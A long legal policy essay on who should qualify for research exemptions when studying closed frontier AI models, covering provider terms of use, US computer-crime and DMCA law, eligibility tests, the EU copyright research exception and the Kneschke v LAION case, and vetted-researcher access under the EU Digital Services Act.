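# Who should qualify for research exemptions covering frontier AI models

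## What a research exemption is and how the law can say who may use it

A research exemption is a rule that permits research that a right, a contract or a criminal law would otherwise forbid. Copyright law contains such rules, and researchers and some legislators want similar ones for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually run these models on their own computers, and customers send questions through a website or, from their own programs, through an application programming interface (API). They keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, secret. An outsider who wants to know whether the model leaks personal data or helps with a cyberattack has to use the same website or API as any customer, on terms the company wrote.

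Drafters of an exemption have to name its beneficiaries, the people and organisations entitled to rely on it. If anyone may claim it, a competitor could copy the model and describe the copying as research. Limiting it to university staff, however, would exclude many of the people who find flaws.

### What restricts research on a closed model

The first restriction on researchers is the contract they accept by using the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar individual users from trying to discover a model's underlying components, extracting output automatically, bypassing safety mitigations or using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain similar bans and limit use to countries and regions the company supports. Ordinary research methods can easily breach these clauses. A researcher who tests whether clever wording can get past a model's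 refusals (a "jailbreak") is trying to bypass a safety mitigation. A script that submits ten thousand test questions through a consumer account is extracting output automatically, although Anthropic permits automated access with an API key.

Training a small model on a large one's answers in order to study the large one is a harder case still. Companies use the terms "model extraction" and "distillation" for querying a closed model to train or improve another model on its answers. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover API customers, forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks". A separate clause forbids using output to develop competing models, with a conditional exception for tools such as classifiers. It is hard to tell from the wording whether a small academic model "competes" with ChatGPT.

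Both companies' consumer terms and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit reverse engineering except where the law rules out such a prohibition. A law that protected reverse engineering for research would therefore change what these contracts prohibit as soon as it took effect. OpenAI's business terms apply the same exception to model extraction too, so a law that protected extraction for research would have the same effect there. The consumer terms make no such exception to their bans on extracting output automatically, bypassing safeguards and building competing models, so a law meant to lift those bans should state that it overrides the contract.

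A breach of a company's terms seldom ends in court. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) notes that damages for a minor breach would typically be small and that the company is more likely to disable the account. That is a heavy penalty for someone researching a closed model, because they cannot study it without an account. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend anyone it finds in breach, or whose use could harm the company or others, and its own support team handles appeals. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found none with comprehensive protection for outside researchers.

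Researchers also seem to worry most about contract law. For *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, who named contract law far more often than any anti-hacking statute. Some had abandoned projects or withheld findings. The study is qualitative and covers much more than AI, so it shows that contract law deters research, but not how much AI research has been lost as a result.

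Computer-crime law is the more frightening threat, though a narrower one. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), creates civil and criminal liability for accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of the system, whatever their purpose. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that an ordinary breach of terms therefore generally doesn't violate the CFAA. But once a company has cut somebody off, Sokhansanj thinks that getting back in with a false account, misrepresented credentials or a proxy could create liability under the CFAA. Park and Albert note that some courts have read a contractual ban combined with a cease-and-desist letter as a sign that authorisation was lacking.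 A researcher who loses an account halfway through a study and opens another to finish it therefore risks liability.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a separate American law, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Most courts apply it even when the use that follows would be lawful. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to add an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official, Suzy Wilson, who said the proposal "simply is not within the scope of 1201". But the Office's reasoning helped researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, it concluded that using jailbreak prompts, opening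 new accounts after a ban and evading rate limits do not in themselves violate Section 1201. Breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably still does. Opening the second account in the example above may therefore be lawful under the DMCA but still risk liability under the CFAA.

Trade secrecy restricts research more through developers' control over access than through lawsuits. Park and Albert explain that reverse engineering is generally not misappropriation unless it breaks a confidentiality agreement or a similar obligation. A model's ordinary answers are also hard to call secret, because any account holder can obtain them. Sokhansanj thinks the position would differ if an outsider obtained a model's full hidden reasoning or the probabilities behind each word. Even without suing, a developer can keep the weights and training data to itself, and a researcher who does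 get to see such material may first have to sign an agreement that limits publication.

### What an exemption removes

A research exemption lifts one or more restrictions and leaves the rest in place. For instance, the DMCA has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, but it gives no protection under the CFAA. Even a statute that covered both would not by itself stop a company from closing a researcher's account. For that reason, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers for two separate promises, one not to take legal action against researchers and one not to suspend their accounts.

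A liability shield gives researchers no more access than any customer has, but it stops the developer or the state from punishing them for using that access. A duty to give access requires the developer to provide something customers do not get, such as internal data or a model without its safeguards, so it usually justifies stricter eligibility rules.

### Four ways to define the beneficiaries

Under a status test, eligibility depends on who the researcher is, for example whether they work for a university or nonprofit. The DMCA's permanent exemption for encryption research, Section 1201(g), contains a mild version, in which one factor is whether the person is studying the field, works in it, or has suitable training or experience. Status is easy to check, often with a letter from an employer, but it is weak evidence of what someone will do with the results.

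A conduct test decides who qualifies by how they do the research. The DMCA's temporary exemption for security research requires the work to be done in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. It does not require a post or a degree, so a hobbyist can qualify. Reporting flaws to the manufacturer before publishing them can count in the researcher's favour but is not required. A conduct test is hard to apply before the research begins, because applicants can only promise how they will do it.

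A purpose test concerns what the research is for. Under the one in the same temporary exemption, researchers must act solely for good-faith security research and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. Who qualifies depends largely on how the drafters define the purpose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that people also test AI systems for discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images, and that this work may not count as "security". A purpose test may also exclude research done for profit, even if the research is good. Dishonest applicants can also claim a good purpose convincingly.

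Accreditation means approval of a person or organisation by an official or recognised body before the work starts. The EU uses it for "vetted researchers", whom national regulators approve to receive non-public data from large online platforms. Approved researchers know that they qualify, a certainty the other tests rarely provide, but they have to wait for approval, and the approving body must still apply some mixture of status, conduct and purpose. Most real rules also combine tests. Section 1201(g), for example, considers the researcher's status, whether the work advances knowledge of encryption, and whether the researcher told the copyright holder.

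### Who decides, and when

The same wording can produce very different results depending on who decides whether a researcher qualifies. Sometimes the developer decides in advance. The DMCA's permanent exemption for security testing, Section 1201(j), applies only if the owner or operator of the system has authorised the test. For a closed model, that would normally give the decision to the company whose product is being tested, which has an obvious reason to turn down its sharpest critics. A regulator deciding in advance has less to lose from an embarrassing finding, but it needs staff who can judge a technical proposal, and applicants have to wait for their decision.

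The alternative is to let people start at once and have a court decide whether they qualify only if someone complains. This leaves researchers unsure whether they are covered, although it looks like the most generous arrangement. Park and Albert report that no defendant has ever successfully invoked the DMCA's permanent exemptions in court and that few have tried, so researchers can only infer the exemptions' scope from the text. Universities and other employers tend to be cautious when the law is unsettled. Researchers interviewed by Pisaniello and colleagues described legal threats as disruptive and costly even when the legal basis was doubtful and no lawsuit followed. A broad exemption that only a judge can confirm may therefore exclude, in practice, some of the people it covers.

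An arbitrator, rather than a judge, may decide a claim for breach of contract. OpenAI's American consumer terms require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account, though the company may still go to court for an order to stop unauthorised use or abuse. A statutory exemption would therefore have to work in arbitration as well as in court.

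### Two errors and what they cost

Every eligibility rule will exclude some people whose research the exemption was meant to protect (wrongful exclusion) and protect some who use research as a cover for copying, attacks or other misuse (wrongful admission). Tightening a rule usually reduces wrongful admissions but increases wrongful exclusions.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between excluding honest applicants and admitting dishonest ones. Of 1,000 applicants, 980 are honest and 20 are dishonest. A strict rule, which requires a university post and references, excludes 30% of the honest applicants and admits 10% of the dishonest ones. A loose rule, which requires a signed statement and a plan, excludes 5% of the honest applicants and admits 60% of the dishonest ones. Each wrongful exclusion counts as one unit of harm, while each wrongful admission counts as 10 units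 in a first scenario and 100 in a second.

| Invented figures | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusions (out of 980 honest applicants) | 294 | 49 |
| Wrongful admissions (out of 20 dishonest applicants) | 2 | 12 |
| Total harm if a wrongful admission does 10 units | 314 | 169 |
| Total harm if a wrongful admission does 100 units | 494 | 1,249 |

The loose rule is better in the first case and the strict rule in the second. The strict rule prevents 10 wrongful admissions but adds 245 wrongful exclusions, so the two rules do equal harm when one wrongful admission is 24.5 times as harmful as one wrongful exclusion. That ratio depends on the proportion of dishonest applicants, and falls to 2 if 200 of the 1,000 are dishonest and the error rates stay the same. In the original example, the strict rule excludes 312 applicants, of whom 294 are honest, as one should expect when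 dishonesty is rare.

Nobody has measured the true ratio for frontier models, and it must vary with what the exemption grants. If it only shields ordinary use, a dishonest applicant gains legal cover for something they could already do. Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They had no exemption. In such a case, an exemption would add to the harm by making it harder for the developer to suspend or sue them, which is serious but limited. If the exemption gives access to a model without its safeguards, admitting one dishonest applicant could do far more damage.

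Wrongly excluding researchers can also do more harm than preventing a paper. Pisaniello and colleagues found researchers who had discovered security flaws and kept them secret for fear of the legal consequences. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the collection of flaws and for silence. The researcher reported refusing, but when a rule scares researchers into keeping flaws secret, their collections become a target for people who would misuse them.

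The arithmetic leaves out some harms. It includes only people who apply, and many who expect a refusal never will. The 294 exclusions would not be scattered, because a strict status test would turn away the same kinds of people each time, along with the questions they tend to ask. The arithmetic also omits the gatekeeper's power to favour friendly researchers without breaking the rule.

### Five applicants

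Five imaginary applicants, all honest, help show where rules differ. They all want to run the same study. They would send a closed frontier model several thousand automated prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, train a small model on the answers to learn why some prompts succeed, and publish the results after warning the developer. A gatekeeper cannot see that the applicants are honest, so it has to judge them by employer, funding, country and past work.

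- A professor at a public university in the EU, who has a permanent post, an ethics committee and a university legal office.
- An unaffiliated researcher in the United States, who has reported flaws in several models and pays for the account personally.
- A nonprofit laboratory in India, which lives on grants and tests how models behave in Indian languages.
- A commercial evaluation firm, which has more technical experience than the others and earns its income from the developers whose models it tests.
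- A professor at a public university in mainland China, whose post, training and publication record match those of the professor in the EU.

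## The EU copyright exception for research organisations

The European Union's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), contains a detailed status test for researchers, which legislators have since reused in laws about platforms and AI. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2021. It contains two exceptions for text and data mining, meaning any automated analysis of digital text or data to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Mining usually requires copying works, and copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission. Before the directive, a university could pay for a journal subscription whose licence prohibited mining.

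### A strong right for a few and a weaker one for everyone

Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for mining if they have lawful access to them and are doing scientific research. Cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries, museums and archives, have the same right. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For online content, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

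| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Does the directive override contracts that forbid mining? | Yes | No |
| How long may users keep copies? | As long as research needs them, including to verify results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |
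| Does it cover copyright in computer programs? | No | Yes |

The directive's recitals, which explain the aims of its articles, give a reason for this difference. According to recital 17, member states should not compensate rightsholders for the research exception because it is limited to entities carrying out scientific research and so would do rightsholders only minimal harm. Limiting the beneficiaries thus helped to justify a strong right. According to recital 18, Article 4 is meant to give companies legal certainty while still letting rightsholders sell licences.

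Article 3 does little for someone studying a closed model. It does not require developers to give anyone an account. It overrides a contract only where the contract blocks the mining of protected works, and it is doubtful that a chatbot's answers are protected works, since no human wrote them. A ban on bypassing safeguards has even less to do with mining protected works.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the exception's definition of a research organisation to decide who can become a vetted researcher. Quintais (2025) explains in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* that the definition matters to people who build models too. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect copyright opt-outs, but a research organisation mining under Article 3 can largely ignore them. Quintais thinks that most of the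 AI Act's other obligations don't apply to such mining either, although they may apply if the organisation later puts its model on the market.

### The definition, element by element

Under Article 2(1), a research organisation can be a university, a research institute or "any other entity". Its primary goal must be scientific research, or education that also involves research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not have preferential access to its results.

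The primary-goal condition applies to the whole organisation, so a company that mainly sells products fails it however good its laboratory is. Research includes the human sciences as well as the natural sciences. Recital 12 lists "hospitals that carry out research" as an example of a research organisation, although most hospitals exist to treat patients. Recitals guide the interpretation of a directive but cannot override its articles, so there is some doubt about whether a general hospital with a small research unit qualifies.

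An organisation can meet the financial condition by being not-for-profit, by reinvesting all its profits in its research, or by having a public-interest mission. Public funding, a national law or a public contract can be evidence of such a mission. A company that pays a dividend can meet the condition only through the mission route. Only that route refers to a member state, so a nonprofit laboratory in India could meet the wording of the not-for-profit route, although the exception would help it only where an EU country's copyright law governed the copying.

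Article 2(1) excludes an organisation only if a company both controls it and gets preferential access to its results. It does not exclude a university because a sponsor with no power over it sees results a month early, or because a controlling company gets the results at the same time as everyone else. Recital 12 is stricter on the second case, since it excludes organisations if a company's control "could result in" preferential access. It gives shareholding and membership as examples of how a company might acquire that control.

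Under recital 11, research organisations keep the exception when they work in public-private partnerships, and they may use a private partner's technology to mine text and data.

Quintais considers the definition complex and expects national versions to differ. Germany's version already differs from the directive's. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act covers universities, research institutes and other institutions that conduct scientific research, whether or not research is their primary goal. It also refers to "non-commercial purposes" where the directive has "not-for-profit basis". That wording became important in the best-known case on the exception.

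### Kneschke v LAION

LAION, a nonprofit association in Hamburg, publishes a free dataset called LAION-5B, which contains links to 5.85 billion online images and a description of each one, but not the images themselves. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the company Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's datasets.

LAION built the dataset in the second half of 2021 by taking links and descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloading the images, and using software to discard pairs in which the image did not match its description. One of the downloaded images was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, from a picture agency's website. The site's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to order LAION to stop copying his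 photograph for AI training datasets.

The court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 (translated with commentary in Pesch 2025). The judges relied on Section 60d, the German version of Article 3. They held that building a dataset can be scientific research even if it produces no new knowledge, because researchers can use the dataset to gain knowledge later. It did not matter whether LAION also developed its own models.

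The court left open whether Section 44b, the German version of Article 4, also permitted the download. It doubted that it did, because it thought the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out even though it was written in ordinary English. LAION's status as a research organisation therefore seems to have decided the case. As Quintais points out, the court suggested that LAION would probably have lost under Article 4 without that status.

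Kneschke argued that LAION was too close to industry to qualify. One co-founder worked for an AI company, which Wolters Kluwer identifies as Stability AI, and another member worked there as a research scientist. Kneschke also produced a 2021 chat in which, on his reading, a co-founder agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000.

The court rejected these arguments. It held that LAION's work was non-commercial because the association gave the dataset away, and that an institution's organisation and funding are irrelevant to whether its work is commercial. Companies' use of the dataset did not change this. The fact that two members worked for a company did not prove that the company had decisive influence over LAION. The court did not decide whether the chat showed preferential access, because Kneschke had not shown that the company controlled LAION, and German law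 puts the burden of proof on the person who alleges control. Wolters Kluwer adds that LAION had said a company provided computing resources in its start-up phase, but the court did not assess this.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, this time relying on both exceptions. On Section 44b, the judges agreed with the lower court that the download was text and data mining, but held that the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, press release, 2025). According to a law firm's analysis, Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025), they found that Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret the wording in 2021.

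The appeal judges also held that Section 60d covered the download. They classed LAION as an "other institution" that conducts research, and as non-commercial because its statutes make it a nonprofit and it publishes its results free of charge. Commercial providers could also use the dataset, but this did not disqualify LAION because no private company had decisive influence over it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a press release from the next court, gives the further reason that anyone, including a company, can use the results of an open-source project. LAION's status mattered less after the appeal ruling than it had in 2024, because a company could have relied on Section 44b on the same facts.

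Kneschke then took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an agency report of the hearing, quotes no ruling on the exceptions. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU Court of Justice. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) wrote that the German court was poised to make such a referral, including on research exemptions. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives the decision date as 17 December 2026. A referral could give all member states a single reading of "research organisation", which Quintais thinks may be necessary.

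The scope of Article 4 will partly determine how much that reading matters. In a separate case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU Court of Justice, concluded on 3 November 2026 that Article 4 generally permits AI training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the court often follows such opinions but does not have to. If it follows this one, research status will matter most for works whose owners have opted out.

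The European Commission is also reviewing the directive. EARE (2026), an alliance that includes research bodies and companies, has asked the Commission to improve how the existing exceptions work instead of proposing new legislation.

### Who gets in and who doesn't

The best argument for the definition is that, like most status tests, it is usually easy to check. A public university can prove its status in minutes, and a charity can show its statutes and accounts. These documents already exist for other purposes, and faking a university is much harder than signing a false statement about one's intentions. Nobody has to judge the quality of a project. The definition also gives gatekeepers little room for favouritism, because a publisher cannot refuse the exception to a research group it dislikes. If a researcher misbehaves, an institution with a reputation and assets can be held responsible.

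These advantages are weaker for "any other entity". A nonprofit association is easier to found than a university, and finding out who controls it requires looking beyond its statutes. The directive also creates no register of research organisations. LAION had to copy the images in 2021 without knowing whether it qualified, won its first ruling three years later and still has no final answer. A small nonprofit unwilling to go to court might have given up.

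The definition does not require competence or good conduct. A university department that has never tested a language model qualifies, as does one with a history of mishandling data. Article 3 adds some conditions for the mining, such as lawful access and secure storage. These may be enough for copyright, where the main danger is that copies leak. Research on a frontier model's ability to help with cyberattacks can do more serious harm, which these conditions were not written to prevent.

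The definition does not cover individuals. Recital 14 extends the exception to "persons attached" to a research organisation but does not explain what attachment means, so an unpaid associate may not know whether they are covered. Researchers with no institution have to rely on Article 4, which rightsholders can opt out of. Member states can be more generous, and Section 60d(3) of the German Copyright Act also protects individual researchers who pursue non-commercial purposes. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) call the limit on beneficiaries problematic and argue that extracting information from protected works should not need an exception at all.

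A nonprofit funded mainly by industry may well qualify as a research organisation. An AI developer might provide 90% of the nonprofit's budget but have no shares, votes or board seats. The nonprofit's staff would know that they could lose their jobs over a critical paper. But the definition sets no limit on corporate funding, and the examples of control in recital 12 are formal ones. It is unclear whether financial dependence alone could amount to decisive influence. In Germany, a challenger would also have to prove such influence, often without access to the funding agreement. A commercial evaluation firm that pays dividends would normally be excluded, even if its work were more independent.

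Free publication helped LAION in both Hamburg courts. It is a sensible safeguard against a company keeping research for itself, but it would do little to prevent model extraction. A company could pay a nonprofit to train a model on the answers of a competitor's model and publish the weights. The company would then get the copy it wanted without having preferential access, because the public would receive the weights at the same time.

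## Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms give researchers data that the platforms otherwise keep private. To decide who qualifies, the DSA uses the copyright directive's definition of a research organisation and adds six conditions, all of which a regulator checks before the research starts. The copyright exception, by contrast, only lets researchers copy works they can already access.

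The duty falls on very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates. These services have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for services established there. In *Time To Deliver*, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) expected most of the work to fall on Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for Meta, X, TikTok and Google.

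### Two classes of beneficiary

Article 40, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data, such as users' viewing histories and the results of a platform's experiments with new features. A wider class of researchers, expressly including those at nonprofit bodies, has a right to data anyone can see on the service, such as public posts.

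| | Vetted researchers, Article 40(4) and (8) | Wider class, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Non-public data specified in a request | Publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible |
| Must they belong to a research organisation? | Yes | No |
| Who receives the application? | A Digital Services Coordinator | The platform |
| Purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU and on measures against them | Research on systemic risks in the EU |
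| Must they promise to publish free of charge? | Yes | No |

Researchers in the wider class don't need a regulator's approval, but they still have to persuade the platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, explains that a coordinator cannot request public data on a researcher's behalf. The company under study is therefore the first to judge whether researchers are independent, can keep the data secure and need it for their project. Researchers rejected by a platform can complain to a coordinator or the Commission. However, the Commission looks for systemic infringement and gives no opinion on individual cases, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. A complaint may therefore do little for a project with a few months' funding.

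In the 2023 civil society letter *The DSA must ensure public data for public interest research*, ECPMF and 58 other signatories asked for a right of appeal to an independent third party. They also wanted approval to cover a researcher or organisation for at least three years, instead of a single project. They argued that Article 40(12) should be a safe harbour, which would at least stop platforms from interfering with public-interest research that complies with privacy law.

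That reading goes further than the wording of Article 40(12), which requires providers to give access but does not mention lawsuits or account suspensions. Someone who collects public posts with their own software, against the platform's terms, would have to rely on a court to infer the protection. The Commission's detailed rules of 2025 do not help, because they do not cover public data, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes.

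### The seven conditions

Those detailed rules are *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and researchers have been able to apply under it since 29 October 2025. The table lists each condition in Article 40(8) and the evidence that the delegated act requires or suggests for it.

| Condition | Kind of test | Evidence |
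|---|---|---|
| (a) Affiliation to a research organisation | Status | An employment contract or proof of another legal association |
| (b) Independence from commercial interests | Status, in relation to the project | A declaration |
| (c) Disclosure of the research funding | Conduct | The funder, and the amount, nature and duration of the contribution |
| (d) Ability to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal data | Conduct, although it depends partly on the institution's resources | A description of the risks and safeguards, perhaps with a commitment letter from the institution |
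| (e) Access that is necessary and proportionate, with results that should serve the permitted purpose | Purpose | Reasons for requesting this data for this length of time |
| (f) Research on systemic risks or on measures against them | Purpose | A description of the planned research |
| (g) Free publication of the results | Conduct | A commitment |

Applicants must meet every condition, so excellent security cannot make up for a missing affiliation. The wider class must meet only conditions (b) to (e) and its own version of the purpose test.

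Conditions (b) and (c) partly fill a gap in the copyright definition, which sets no limit on corporate funding. The staff of a nonprofit funded by a technology company must also be independent from commercial interests to become vetted researchers, and Coimisiún na Meán warns that disclosing such interests is not enough.

Applicants need to provide little evidence of their independence, though. The European Commission's *DSA Entwurf der delegierten Verordnung zum Datenzugang*, the draft of October 2024, called for documents demonstrating independence. The final act accepts a declaration, limited to commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". Applicants also have to disclose only the funding that supports the project. If the company pays a nonprofit applicant's rent and salaries but doesn't fund the study, the coordinator might not learn of it from the application.

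Conditions (e) and (f) depend on the meaning of "systemic risk". The DSA's list includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Most social research on a large platform could fit that list. But Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, points out that access depends on how the coordinator in the platform's home country interprets the term, and so on that regulator's priorities. Because so many platforms are based in Ireland, the Irish regulator has a great deal of influence over what European researchers can study.

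### One application, step by step

A professor at a Dutch university might want to know whether a video platform established in Ireland steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough. Public data would not be enough here, because public pages do not show which videos the platform recommended to which teenagers.

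The professor then has to decide which data to request. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data, but it need not be complete. Applicants may also request data that the catalogue omits, although they have to work out for themselves that it exists. The request must be necessary and proportionate, so they cannot ask for everything.

The professor submits the application through the DSA data access portal, which the Commission runs. Each application covers one platform. The professor can send it directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, or to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it to Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision either way. It expects many applications, so it encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own country's coordinator. It assesses documents only in English or Irish.

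Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days from submission either to issue a "reasoned request", which obliges the platform to provide the data, or to tell the professor why it cannot issue one. It can extend the deadline if it gives reasons and a new date, and the European Commission's delegated act sets no limit on the extension. The regulator may consult independent experts. Irish law, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), also lets it demand more information from an applicant before it decides.

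If the regulator approves the application, it grants vetted status and issues the reasoned request at the same time. The request sets the dates when access begins and ends and specifies how the professor will receive the data, such as by file transfer or through a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers can analyse data without taking it away. The regulator publishes a summary on the portal so that later applicants can see what kinds of request succeed.

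The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can object only that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.

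When a platform objects on security or trade-secret grounds, the coordinator must consider whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned form of access already reduces it. Under the delegated act's recitals, commercial considerations may justify changing the means of access but not an automatic refusal. For instance, if the platform argued that the professor's data would reveal how its recommendation system works, the coordinator could replace the file transfer with a secure environment. If the platform instead claims that the data does not exist, Van de Kerkhof sees little opportunity for the researcher or the coordinator to verify this, because the catalogues can be incomplete.

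The developer of a closed AI model could object on trade-secret grounds to almost any request for internal data. Under Article 40 it would have to convince a regulator that the objection was valid, whereas under an ordinary access programme it could just refuse.

Neither ground for amendment concerns the researcher's eligibility. According to Matheson, an Irish law firm, a platform that believes the professor should not have qualified may have to appeal the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits.

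If the platform disagrees with the decision on its amendment request, it can ask for mediation. The platform pays all the costs. The coordinator can decline to take part, and if the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands. The professor may join only if the coordinator invites them.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Coordinator issues a reasoned request or explains why it cannot | 80 working days from the application, with possible extension |
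| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days from the request |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days from that decision |
| Coordinator and platform appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the mediation request |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days from its start |

Van de Kerkhof adds these periods up to 150 working days, while Seiling and colleagues reach 175 because they include the 25 working days for requesting and setting up mediation. Both count the two 15-day periods as working days, although Article 40 calls them "days". The lower total is about seven months without any extension, and van de Kerkhof warns that researchers on fixed-term funding may receive the data after their money has run out. As of 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European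 Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation, objected to the draft mediation procedure. Only platforms could start it, and CDT Europe feared that they would have an incentive to abuse it. It wanted researchers to be able to seek mediation too, for example when a platform sent them incomplete data. The Commission still let only platforms start mediation, but it added the time limits and the rule that the coordinator's decision stands if mediation fails.

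The professor can use the data only for the approved project. A doctoral student who joins the team later needs a new application. According to Coimisiún na Meán, the professor also may not show the data to peer reviewers. This restriction protects the platform's users but makes it harder for other scientists to check the findings.

The coordinator must end the access if it finds, after an investigation, that the professor no longer meets the conditions. It can investigate on its own initiative or because of information from a third party, and Article 40 does not prevent the platform from being that third party. The professor has a right to respond before the coordinator withdraws access. Carelessness with the data or a change of job could be a reason for withdrawal. If the professor left the university for a company halfway through the study, they would no longer meet condition (a), even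 if they had handled the data carefully.

### Researchers outside the EU

The definition of a research organisation contains no geographical limit. Vermeulen (2024), in *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec's conclusion that the organisation can be "anywhere in the world", but the research must concern risks in the EU. CDT Europe asked the Commission to state explicitly that foreign universities and civil society organisations can apply. The final act does not say so explicitly, but it contains rules on sending data outside the EU, which Seiling and colleagues take as confirmation that foreign organisations can apply.

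The difficulty for foreign applicants is getting personal data transferred to them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, personal data can go freely to a country if the Commission has found that the country protects such data well enough (an "adequacy decision"). For other countries, the sender usually needs a transfer mechanism, such as a contract in which the recipient accepts European standards.

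The 2024 draft of the delegated act would have required coordinators to consult the national data protection authority about any transfer that an adequacy decision did not cover. Vermeulen predicted that the authority might then determine in practice whether an applicant was eligible, because coordinators would be reluctant to proceed after a negative opinion.

The Commission made consulting data protection authorities optional in the final act. Van de Kerkhof sees this as a risk to data protection, although he accepts that the authorities are overburdened and could have slowed applications down. They still have the power to assess whether an international data transfer complies with the GDPR. The Commission lists such transfers among the reasons for exceeding the 80 working days, and a reasoned request that involves one must address the need for a transfer mechanism.

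A rule about data can therefore decide who gets access. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory in India proposes the same study of teenagers and self-harm videos as the Dutch professor. Its statutes may satisfy condition (a). Under condition (d), it must also show that it can protect the teenagers' personal data, and the platform needs a lawful way to send that data to India. The laboratory may have to pay for legal advice on whether Indian law would let the authorities demand the data. If it cannot settle these questions, the coordinator can refuse the application for inadequate data protection, so the laboratory's location can keep it from getting access even though no provision excludes Indian researchers.

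Adequacy decisions help fewer researchers than a list of countries suggests. Vermeulen lists decisions for Argentina, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, Uruguay, the UK and the US, but not for India or China. The American decision covers only organisations that have certified they follow a particular set of privacy rules, and the Canadian one covers only commercial organisations. A professor at an American or Canadian university may therefore need the same paperwork as the laboratory in India.

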